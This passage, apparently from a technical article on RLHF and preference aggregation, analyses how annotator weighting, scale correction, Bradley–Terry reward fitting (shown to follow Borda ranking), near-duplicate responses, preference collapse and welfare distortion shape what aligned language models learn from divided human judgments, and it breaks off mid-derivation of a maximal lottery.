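Ali and colleagues also converted the five-point toxicity ratings to coarser scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version dropped all neutral ratings, so it again had less data. The same people might also have answered differently if the survey had offered only two options.

The groups of annotators differed in their ratings, though less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, that ratio would mean that 45% of men did. Likewise, if half of White participants agreed that a response showed emotional awareness, the "44%" higher ratings from Black participants would mean that 59% of them agreed.

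Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These gaps are smaller than the gap between averaging and majority vote. The emotional awareness scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, whose scoring may match some groups' views better than others', so conservatives might be quite satisfied with the models trained on their ratings.

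Agreement within each group was low. Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. A single score per group would therefore still hide much of the disagreement among its members.

Finally, the team compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In training on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity more than GRPO did (by 0.159 against 0.020) and raised emotional awareness more (by 0.084 against 0.029). This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the paper explains how a human rating becomes a reward but not how GRPO scored newly generated responses that no person had rated.

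Adding the emotional-awareness ratings also made the reduction in toxicity smaller than the 0.243 achieved by DPO on toxicity alone. DPO on toxicity alone had raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than the combined training did. Pooling labels for two qualities requires choosing how to weight them, as does pooling labels from two people.

### Counting comparisons or counting people

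A developer who never merges the labels on an item still combines annotators' preferences across prompts, because all the labels train one network. The usual loss weights every comparison equally, so an annotator's influence grows with the number of comparisons they complete.

Suppose two annotators prefer long responses and label 60 comparisons each, while eight prefer short ones and label 6 each. If they label similar items, the long responses win by 120 to 48, and the fitted gap is about 0.92 in their favour, although 80% of the annotators prefer the short ones. Real datasets can be at least as uneven. In the part of PRISM that *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses, annotators contributed between 6 and 144 ratings each. Rankings add to the imbalance, since a long ranking yields many more comparisons than a short one.

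To give N people equal weight, a developer can divide each person's loss by nᵢ, the number of comparisons that person made:

L(r) = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ln σ(r(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ) − r(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ))

In the example, each of the eight now counts as much as each of the two, so the fitted gap becomes ln(8/2), or 1.39, in favour of short responses. The result still goes against some annotators, but they are now the two in the minority rather than the eight in the majority.

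Weighting people equally makes the estimate noisier, because a few comparisons from the less active annotators now carry much of the weight. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 168 weighted comparisons in the example are about as informative as 73 equally weighted ones. Weighting people equally is still the better choice when annotators differ mostly in taste, but when their differences are mostly noise, it wastes data and weighting comparisons equally is better.

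A developer who knows the annotators' backgrounds can also weight their labels so that the sample resembles a population. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing this method, called poststratification, from survey research. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. About 19% of the participants in the study by Ali and colleagues called themselves conservative or rather conservative. If the population had twice that share, each of them would get a weight of 2 and everyone else about 0.77. The correction assumes that the conservatives who joined the study resemble those who did not.

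### Correcting for personal use of the scale

Giving each annotator equal weight does not correct for differences in how they use the rating scale. Among the ten annotators above, B wins on average ratings only if one point from the three dissenters is worth more than 7/12 of a point from the others. If the dissenters spread their ratings twice as widely as the others for the same strength of preference, correcting for this halves their four-point gaps. B then gets 6 points and A gets 7, so A wins.

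Raj's method, PEBS, estimates such habits from each person's other ratings. It assumes that annotator j's rating of a response is

rating = αⱼ · r + βⱼ + noise

where r is the score from a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. The offset βⱼ captures how generous the annotator is, and the slope αⱼ how many rating points they give for each point of reward. Raj first fits a line to each annotator's ratings. With few ratings, such a line is unreliable, so the method then pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is

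ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much the true values vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in the estimate for this person, which shrinks as they rate more responses. Suppose τ² is 100 for the offset and a single rating has a noise variance of 500. If an annotator appears, from five ratings, to be 20 points more generous than average, V is 500/5 = 100 and ω is 0.5, so the method's estimate is 10 points. After 20 ratings with the same result, ω would be 0.8 and the estimate 16 points.

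Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM annotators by predicting ratings that the fit had not used. With one line for everybody, the typical error was 25.5 points on the 100-point scale. A separate line for each annotator reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58% over the single line. When Raj used earlier ratings to predict later ones, the improvement was 7.55%. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to beat the single line, while separate lines without the pull towards the average needed 20.

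Most of the gain comes from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting the slopes alone. Offsets matter when different people rate different responses, as in PRISM's nested design or in the data of Ali and colleagues, because a response may get a low rating only because its annotator was harsh. But offsets cancel when one person compares two responses, so training on each person's own comparisons does not need this correction.

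The correction also doesn't change which response the reward model predicts a person will prefer. A line with a positive slope keeps scores in the same order, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without PEBS. Averaging the corrected scores over annotators doesn't change the order either, because they all start from the same r. In the RLHF formula for the best policy, the normalising term Z(x) cancels any offset, and a slope of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β. Using PEBS in this way can therefore change how far the policy moves, but not which responses it moves towards.

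Raj reports much larger gains from relabelling the PRISM pairs with corrected rewards and training new models on them with DPO, which raised accuracy on pairs from unseen users by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points. Since the correction doesn't change which of an annotator's two responses has the higher reward, the gains may come from replacing noisy human labels with the reward model's labels. Relabelling with uncorrected rewards would test this.

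To change the winner among the ten annotators, a developer would have to apply the correction in reverse, converting each rating to a common scale with (rating − βⱼ)/αⱼ before averaging. This is risky because an annotator with a shallow slope may use only the middle of the scale, or may not share the pooled taste that r measures. In the second case, dividing by the small slope would magnify ratings that have little to do with r. Items that everybody agrees on would give a cleaner measure of how people use the scale.

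On MultiPref, where annotators made graded choices instead of rating on a continuous scale, Raj's formula for forecasting the benefit of PEBS predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. On PRISM, PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of annotators. The method pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so if members of under-represented groups have rated less, it will erase more of what is distinctive about them. Knowing which group someone belongs to cannot make up for missing ratings. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender was clearly linked to the offset, and it explained under 2% of the variation.

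## The voting rule inside reward training

Even if a developer skips all these corrections and trains a reward model on the raw comparisons, training still acts as a voting rule, because the Bradley–Terry loss combines conflicting choices into one score per response. When there are only two responses, the one the majority chose gets the higher score, but when there are three or more, a response can win every head-to-head vote and still get only the second-highest score.

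Suppose 100 annotators compare every pair among three responses to one prompt. Fifty-one rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. C is a weaker paraphrase of B, so everyone prefers B to C.

| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score | Majority wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 1 | 0.71 |
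| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | 0 | −0.80 |

A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. A response's Borda score is its average vote share against the other responses. B scores (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745, because it nearly ties with A and beats C unanimously. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit all 300 comparisons, with A's set to zero. B ranks first on these scores, with an implied 67% chance of beating A, although most annotators prefer A.

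### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y as a candidate for comparison, and P(y ≻ z) the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is then

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z)

A response drawn against itself counts as half a win. (The table leaves out these self-comparisons, which doesn't affect the order when all responses are equally common.) The theorem says that if every response can take any score, independently of the others, and the loss has a finite minimum, then the best-fitting scores rank the responses exactly as their Borda scores do. The proof takes three steps:

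1. For one pair, the loss is −P(y ≻ z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z ≻ y) ln σ(r(z) − r(y)). Its slope with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted share of the vote minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, these slopes must cancel for each response when weighted by D(z). So Σ_z D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).
3. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response therefore has a higher Borda score if and only if it has a higher fitted score.

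In the example, the fit gives B 67% of the vote against A and 82% against C. The true shares are 49% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but each pair adds up to 149%. Minimising the loss makes each response's predicted total match its true total, without necessarily matching its share in each contest.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it, all assuming that choices really follow a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly the form above. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat the annotator's identity as one kind of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is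 not an input to the reward model.

The criterion an annotator applies can also be hidden context. Annotators for Anthropic's HH dataset judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The three researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to get round safety training, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained on the harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. This intermediate result is consistent with a vote between the two criteria, but also with almost any other way of pooling the labels.

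The ranking stays the same under two common changes to the training method. Developers often add a penalty (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to keep scores finite. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this adds λr(y) to the left side of the equation in step 2, and that side still increases with r(y). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO's implied scores also follow the Borda ranking, although a response with a high Borda score can remain rare if the starting model seldom produced it.

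### Compromise or majority

There is a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 49 annotators rank A last. Borda scores tend to reward responses that most people find acceptable, and Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary gets the highest Borda score, although neither group with a strong preference wants it. It leads by only about 0.503 to 0.498, because Shirali and colleagues assume that people with weak preferences often choose at random. If everyone always chose the summary they preferred from each pair, it would lead by 0.67 to 0.42.

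*Distributional Preference Learning* points out that Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 supporters of A falsely ranked C above B, A would keep its score of 0.51, B's would fall to 0.49 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win. But at least 48 of the 51 would have to lie, and they would need to know which responses were competing. Paid annotators who see a few responses at a time are unlikely to do this, though an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

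The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. It puts A first, with two wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers apply this rule, perhaps unintentionally, when they replace each pair's labels with the majority label before training. The rule's weakness is that a narrow majority counts as much as a unanimous one. If two annotators moved from the first group to the second, A would drop from first place to last under Copeland, while its Borda score would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There is then no Condorcet winner, and one proposal is to aim for a random mixture of responses.

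Merging labels produces the Copeland ranking only if each merged label reflects the majority of the whole population. Suppose a developer collects three labels for each comparison, on many similar prompts, and trains on the majority labels. If 51% of the population prefers A to B and 51% prefers A to C, a majority of three randomly drawn annotators will favour A in only 51.5% of each of these comparisons. B still beats C every time, so the reward model still ranks B first.

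### Votes that depend on the candidates

If the developer removes C, A beats B by 0.51 to 0.49. The fitted gap moves from 0.71 in B's favour to 0.04 in A's, although the annotators have not changed their minds about A or B. C helped B only because annotators preferred B to C. This effect is harder to defend than a preference for compromise, because B being better than its own weaker paraphrase is no evidence about A.

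The developer doesn't need to remove C altogether. Let p be the share of annotators who rank the responses A, B, C, let everyone else rank them B, C, A, and let q be C's share of the sampled responses, with A and B equally common. Then

Borda(B) − Borda(A) = q/2 − (p − 1/2)

B overtakes A once C's share of the candidates, q, exceeds 2p − 1. That threshold is 2% with a 51–49 split in A's favour and 40% with a 70–30 split, so a larger majority for A is harder to overturn.

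Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in an example with two types of user who feel strongly about different responses. Two responses were almost exactly tied in a direct vote, and raising the share of a third from 2% to 4% changed which of them DPO favoured. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the result holds even with infinite data.

They also looked for the effect in opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, one of which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all answers were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it second or third. A moderate change to the sampling put another answer first. The respondents were describing their own plans, not judging which answer a model should give. The example shows that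 real divisions of opinion can produce such reversals, but not how often they occur in preference datasets.

Two projects could therefore recruit the same annotators and still train models towards different answers if they chose candidates as differently as PRISM and Community Alignment did.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, so a set of sampled candidates may contain many versions of one answer and few of another. In the example with a 70–30 split, A initially scores 0.70 and B scores 0.65. If we add a near-copy of C, so similar that annotators choose between the two at random, A's score stays at 0.70. But every annotator prefers B to both C and the near-copy, so B's score rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.77. B now wins, even though the near-copy adds almost no information about what people want.

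Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy has little effect on the other scores, and the copy gets nearly the same score as the original. They prove that standard reward fitting fails this test. Their remedy is to give each response a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. Distance here means distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents texts. The loss becomes

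L(r) = − Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. C and its near-copy now share the weight that C had alone. If A, B and C started with equal weights, A leads again.

The remedy does not make A win in the original 51–49 example. C would need a weight below about 2%, and a paraphrase that shares B's region equally would get far more than that. The guarantee assumes that annotators find nearby responses almost equally good, but in this example all 100 prefer B to C. A paraphrase with one clumsy sentence could easily have an embedding close to the original's but do much worse in comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note another limit, that the weights depend on the developer's choice of embedding, distance measure and response space.

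Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators and neural networks as reward models. Adding clones changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. A developer can also address the problem earlier by sampling more varied candidates.

### Losing a unanimous vote

If every annotator prefers B to C, B will score higher than C as long as each response's score can be set independently. Anyone who prefers C to a third response must also prefer B to it, so B does at least as well as C against every other response, and it wins their direct comparison. But a real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so adjusting them to fit one comparison affects the others, and B could end up scoring below C.

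Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such case, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its fixed features and training chooses only the weights. They proved that with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any similar convex loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best-fitting weights reverse a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that one parameter value in the published proof is wrong, but that the proof holds once it is corrected.

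*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a construction that needs only four responses in the linear case. In it, two annotators always prefer the response with more of feature 1, and a third prefers the one with more of feature 2.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score if both weights are −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P⁺ | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
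| Q | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| R | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.87 |

All three annotators prefer P⁺ to P. They split two to one on every other pair, and the majority prefers R to Q and both of these to P and P⁺. The scores that best fit these disputed votes are about 0 for P and P⁺, 0.52 for Q and 0.88 for R, and only weights close to −1 on both features can produce them. Both weights are therefore negative, although no annotator dislikes either feature, and P⁺ scores just below P. Positive weights would rank P⁺ above P but fit Q and R badly. P and P⁺ are so similar that wrongly ranking P higher raises the loss by only about 0.001 compared with scoring them equally.

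Hollender and Kraiczy compare reward training to spending a limited budget. When annotators disagree, a large gap between two responses' scores fits some of the labels badly, so training can separate the scores only so far. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence over which responses are separated.

In this example, the reversed gap of 0.002 would have almost no effect on a trained policy. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur with real rankings from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to 500 of these rankings at a time, using fixed embeddings with 768 features. The model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises reversals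 directly, reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. All four figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would rank new statements. Five people can also agree by chance, and some of the reversed majorities may reflect the Borda rule rather than a shortage of parameters.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that reward models more flexible than linear ones can still reverse unanimous votes. This can happen when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and bounded parameters. But they choose the responses after fixing the size of the model, and a larger model needs a larger counterexample. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 112 responses. A network large enough to give every response in a dataset its own score would respect all the unanimous votes in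 that dataset, though not necessarily on new responses. Developers also usually train the features along with the final weights, whereas the linear proof holds the features fixed. The results therefore rule out a general guarantee for models of limited size, but they do not show that any particular reward model in use reverses unanimous votes.

Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can also violate unanimity. They propose filling the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear score could put there without reversing a unanimous vote. This works if a linear score can represent each annotator's ranking, but the developer needs to know which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in every pair. Ge and colleagues present the method as a theoretical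 result and don't claim that it outperforms existing training.

Hollender and Kraiczy instead consider the data. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. No real dataset meets these conditions, but a developer could get closer to them by reweighting the comparisons. Even if the conditions are met, the scores can go against a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest treating written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters. A handful of principles will all favour the same response far more often than thousands of annotators will, so unanimity would matter more in practice.

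### From scores to responses

In the earlier 70–30 example, the policy matched the annotators at β = 1 but almost never wrote the minority's response at β = 0.1. Here, if the starting model makes A, B and C equally likely, the policy at β = 1 writes B in 58% of responses, A in 29% and C in 13%. At β = 0.1, it writes B in 99.9% of responses and A, the first choice of 51 out of 100 annotators, in about one in 1,200. If the developer had left out C, the policy would have written A in about 60% of responses at β = 0.1.

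In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this sharpening, in which the trained model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They emphasise that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses and training maximises the score with no penalty, the model will always give that response. In the three-response example, sharpening is applied to the Borda ranking, so the majority's preference is the one that disappears.

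Raising β to 1 doesn't generally restore the annotators' proportions either, because the starting model also affects the result. If it wrote A 10% of the time and B 90%, training on a 70–30 preference for A would raise A to only about 21%. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with other f-divergences, which also measure distance from the starting model, does not remove this bias. Stopping training early limits the sharpening but doesn't change the distribution that training moves the model toward.

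Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − ln π(y | x), and the best policy is then

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_z exp(r(x, z))

The starting model no longer appears in the formula, and a 70–30 split between two responses stays at 70–30. The tested version applies this only to responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the proportions implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%). Both models are small and old by current standards. The measure is also close to what the method optimises, and it compares the policy with the reward model rather than with people.

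Preference matching therefore keeps any distortion already in the scores. In the three-response example, the model would write B 58% of the time and A 29%, although the annotators split 49 to 51 between them. It would write C 13% of the time, although everyone prefers B to C. Preference matching also suits only a developer who wants distributional pluralism, since always giving the majority's response would please more users.

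Matching is also sensitive to near-duplicates in a way that the KL penalty is not. Suppose the candidates are A, B and a reworded copy of B that everyone likes as much as B, and that 51% of annotators prefer A to either version of B. The matching policy produces the three in the ratio 51 : 49 : 49, so adding the copy reduces A's share from 51% to 34%. Under the KL penalty, A's share doesn't change if the starting model divides B's probability between the two wordings.

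## What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Borda, Copeland and preference matching all start from the share of people who prefer each response to each of the others. Even exact shares for every pair would not show which response gives people the highest average welfare, because a vote records which response someone prefers but not by how much.

### The same votes from two populations

Suppose 80% of people mildly prefer A and choose it 70% of the time, while 20% strongly prefer B and choose A 1% of the time. If each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own scores, the choice rates imply the score gaps below. The last row describes a different population, in which everyone has the same mild preference for A.

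| People | Chance of choosing A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with a mild preference | 70% | +0.85 |
| 20% with a strong preference | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average of this population | 56% | −0.24 |
| Uniform population | 56% | +0.25 |

Response A wins 56% of comparisons in both populations, but B is better on average in the mixed population. Without annotator identifiers, a dataset with one comparison per person looks the same in both cases, however large it is, so no training method can pick the better response in both.

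This happens because the logistic function flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences shift fewer votes per unit of strength than mild ones. The minority's gap is more than five times as large as the majority's, but it moves the choice rate only about two and a half times as far from 50%.

The example assumes that a gap in Bradley–Terry scores measures welfare. But someone who picks B 99% of the time may care a great deal about the choice, or may read more carefully than other people.

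Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, even with only two responses and two types of user. One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies its members' scores by a large number γ, and adds indifferent people until the original members make up 1/γ of the total. The average scores stay the same for every γ, but as γ grows, nearly all the labels come from indifferent people, and the votes on every pair approach a 50–50 split. The same construction works for every possible ranking, so populations with different rankings can produce nearly identical votes, and an algorithm cannot reliably tell them apart.

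Choices don't reveal constants added to all of one person's scores, so a method of combining scores gives a definite ranking only if such constants don't change the ranking. The average is a natural target because weighted averages meet this condition. Maximising the lowest score doesn't, so a developer who wants to help the worst-off group needs other evidence of who is badly off.

### How much welfare can be lost

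If people's utilities can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss from choosing the wrong response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, limit each person's utility u for a response to between 0 and 1, and assume that the person prefers A to B with probability σ(η(u(A) − u(B))). The number η sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

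A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method's policy always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

Suppose that in the mixed population η is 4.6, the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, and the majority values A at 0.18 and B at 0. The average utility is then 0.20 for B and 0.15 for A, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 1.36. If the majority valued A at 0.98 and B at 0.80 instead, everyone would choose as before, but the ratio would be only 1.07. Distortion depends on how good the responses are in absolute terms, which comparisons don't show.

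Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

once there are many possible responses. For Borda, which is what reward training amounts to when nothing limits how far the policy can move, they prove that distortion never exceeds D². They also show that Borda's guarantee is strictly worse than D, and is at least about η when η is large.

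| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper limit for Borda (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Guarantees get weaker as annotators become more reliable, because an annotator who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is.

The lower limit comes from a population whose votes are tied on every pair of responses. With η = 5, suppose 9.2% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, and everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.04. Each minority member's preference is 25 times as strong as a majority member's but shifts the vote only about 10 times as far, which is just enough to balance the larger group. The special response therefore cannot be distinguished from the others using the data,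 even though its average utility is 0.092 and theirs is 0.036.

Reward training can do much worse once a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting model. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a tiny minority loves response b, while the majority loves c and slightly prefers a to b. Most comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c, and the minority's enthusiasm puts b ahead. But the starting model almost never writes c, so training can only shift probability between a and b, and b gains because its score is higher. The distortion grows exponentially with η. The example only works if the comparisons come from a very different mix of responses than the starting model writes. How bad distortion can get when the two mixes match is an open question.

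### Asking each person for more

Second labels from the same people would distinguish the two populations. In the mixed population, two different people disagree about A and B 49% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 34% of the time. In the uniform population, both figures are 49%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that the difference between these two rates is exactly half of what it calls persistent disagreement, which is the variance across people of each person's average answer when A counts as +1 and B as −1.

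The formula assumes that the second answer is a fresh choice. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which is a reason to wait a few days before asking again.

Repeated labels still don't reveal how many people have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. Saravanan and colleagues recommend averaging out the noise when people waver, personalising when they hold fixed opposing views, and asking a further question when they have no preference. Letting annotators abstain measures the last group directly, but a developer also needs repeated labels to separate all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

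With three responses, a developer can learn more from each person without repeating a question. Suppose half of a population always ranks A, B, C and the other half always ranks C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Two kinds of question would expose the difference:

- **Two comparisons per person.** In the divided population, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C. In the indifferent one, only half do.
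- **A favourite among three.** In the divided population, A and C each get half the choices and B gets none. In the indifferent one, each gets a third.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves a general version of the second result. It assumes that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between people. If each person chooses once between two responses, the data cannot identify how those weights are distributed in the population, but one choice among three responses per person is enough. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are also enough in models of this kind, under mild conditions. These proofs assume unlimited annotators and features that capture everything people care about, so they show what is possible in principle,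 not how many labels a real project would need.

The four-way choices in Community Alignment and the rankings behind InstructGPT contain this information. Splitting them into separate pairs before training discards it if the data doesn't record which pairs came from the same person.

Extra answers from each person help only if the developer is willing to choose a response that the majority votes against. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, the limit D still applies to every rule, including Borda, that gives little or no probability to a response that loses all its head-to-head votes. In the mixed population, too, the developer must choose B to maximise average welfare, although A wins the vote.

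Response times are easier to collect, because the software can record them while annotators work. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better to them, so quick votes for B and slow votes for A would suggest that B's supporters care more. Halpern and colleagues list response times among the signals that can give information about the strength of preferences. When annotators compare language model responses, the time also depends on how long the responses are and how fast the annotator reads, so a developer would have to correct for both.

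### Correcting DPO

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to adjust DPO. Standard DPO treats the share of votes for A as if it came from one person with the average score gap. Their correction adds a term for how much the gap varies between people, in five steps:

1. Collect pairs of comparisons in which the same person made both. The two can concern different prompts.
2. Train a model to predict the probability that one person will choose a given response in each of two comparisons.
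3. Ask this model about the same comparison twice. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, the prediction estimates the average of p² over people, and a second query with the responses swapped gives the average of p. Together they yield the variance of p.
4. Convert this into V, the variance of the score gap, by dividing it by the square of the logistic function's slope.
5. In the DPO loss, replace the predicted probability σ(h) with σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V, where h is the gap implied by the policy and σ″ is the second derivative of σ.

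Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO, while the theory suggests setting it to 1. Step 1 needs only annotator identifiers, so existing datasets such as PRISM could supply the pairs. Step 3 is the weak point because the model has to extrapolate from pairs of different comparisons to pairs in which both comparisons are the same.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of user, each with a different ideal. DPO favoured responses near the middle type's ideal, although the average score was highest near the other two ideals. With α = 1, the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average score, and larger values of α strengthened that preference.

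The correction doesn't fix the estimate in the 80–20 example. The variance of p there is 0.076, and with α = 1 the estimated gap moves from 0.25 in A's favour to about 0.37, further from the true value of −0.24. The formula accounts for how widely preferences vary, but not for the fact that all the strong ones favour B.

If someone from every type of user labels every item, the average score gap can be recovered exactly by training only on the items where all types agree. The mixed population can be split into five equally common types, four that mildly prefer A and one that strongly prefers B. All five choose A with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.01, or 0.24%, and B with probability 0.3⁴ × 0.99, or 0.80%, so when they agree, the odds are 3.34 to 1 in favour of B. The logarithm of these odds divided by five is 0.24, which is B's average lead. The method works because the odds that a unanimous choice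 is B are the product of each type's odds of choosing B, so their logarithm is the sum of the score gaps.

However, only about 1% of the items in this example would be usable. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, under Bradley–Terry choices, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer cannot use items with a disagreement. To use those items, one must fit a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores, which requires knowing or estimating the types.

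They also tried the exact loss on Llama-3-8B, using prompts and responses from Anthropic's HH dataset and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Compared with training on anonymous labels, the exact loss raised agreement with the true average score from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But to avoid discarding items, they redrew the simulated labels until all three types agreed. Real annotators would have to answer the same question many times, so the gain is weak evidence of what the method would achieve on a fixed labelling budget.

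### When majorities form a cycle

Another approach is to leave preference strength unknown and try to make better use of the votes. A reward model's single scale cannot represent circular majority preferences. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, although nobody's ranking is circular. The Borda scores are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C, so a model trained on the reward with a weak KL penalty would produce B almost every time, even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

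A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other response, or mixture of responses, beats on average. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The winning margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, the lottery must tie with each response:

- **Against A:** it loses 0.3 whenever it draws B and gains 0.2 whenever it draws C, so 0.3b = 0.2c.
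- **Against B:** it gains 0.3 with A and loses 0.5 with C, so 0.3a = 0.5c.
- **Against C:** it loses 0.2 with A and gains 0.5 with B, so 0.2a = 0.5b.

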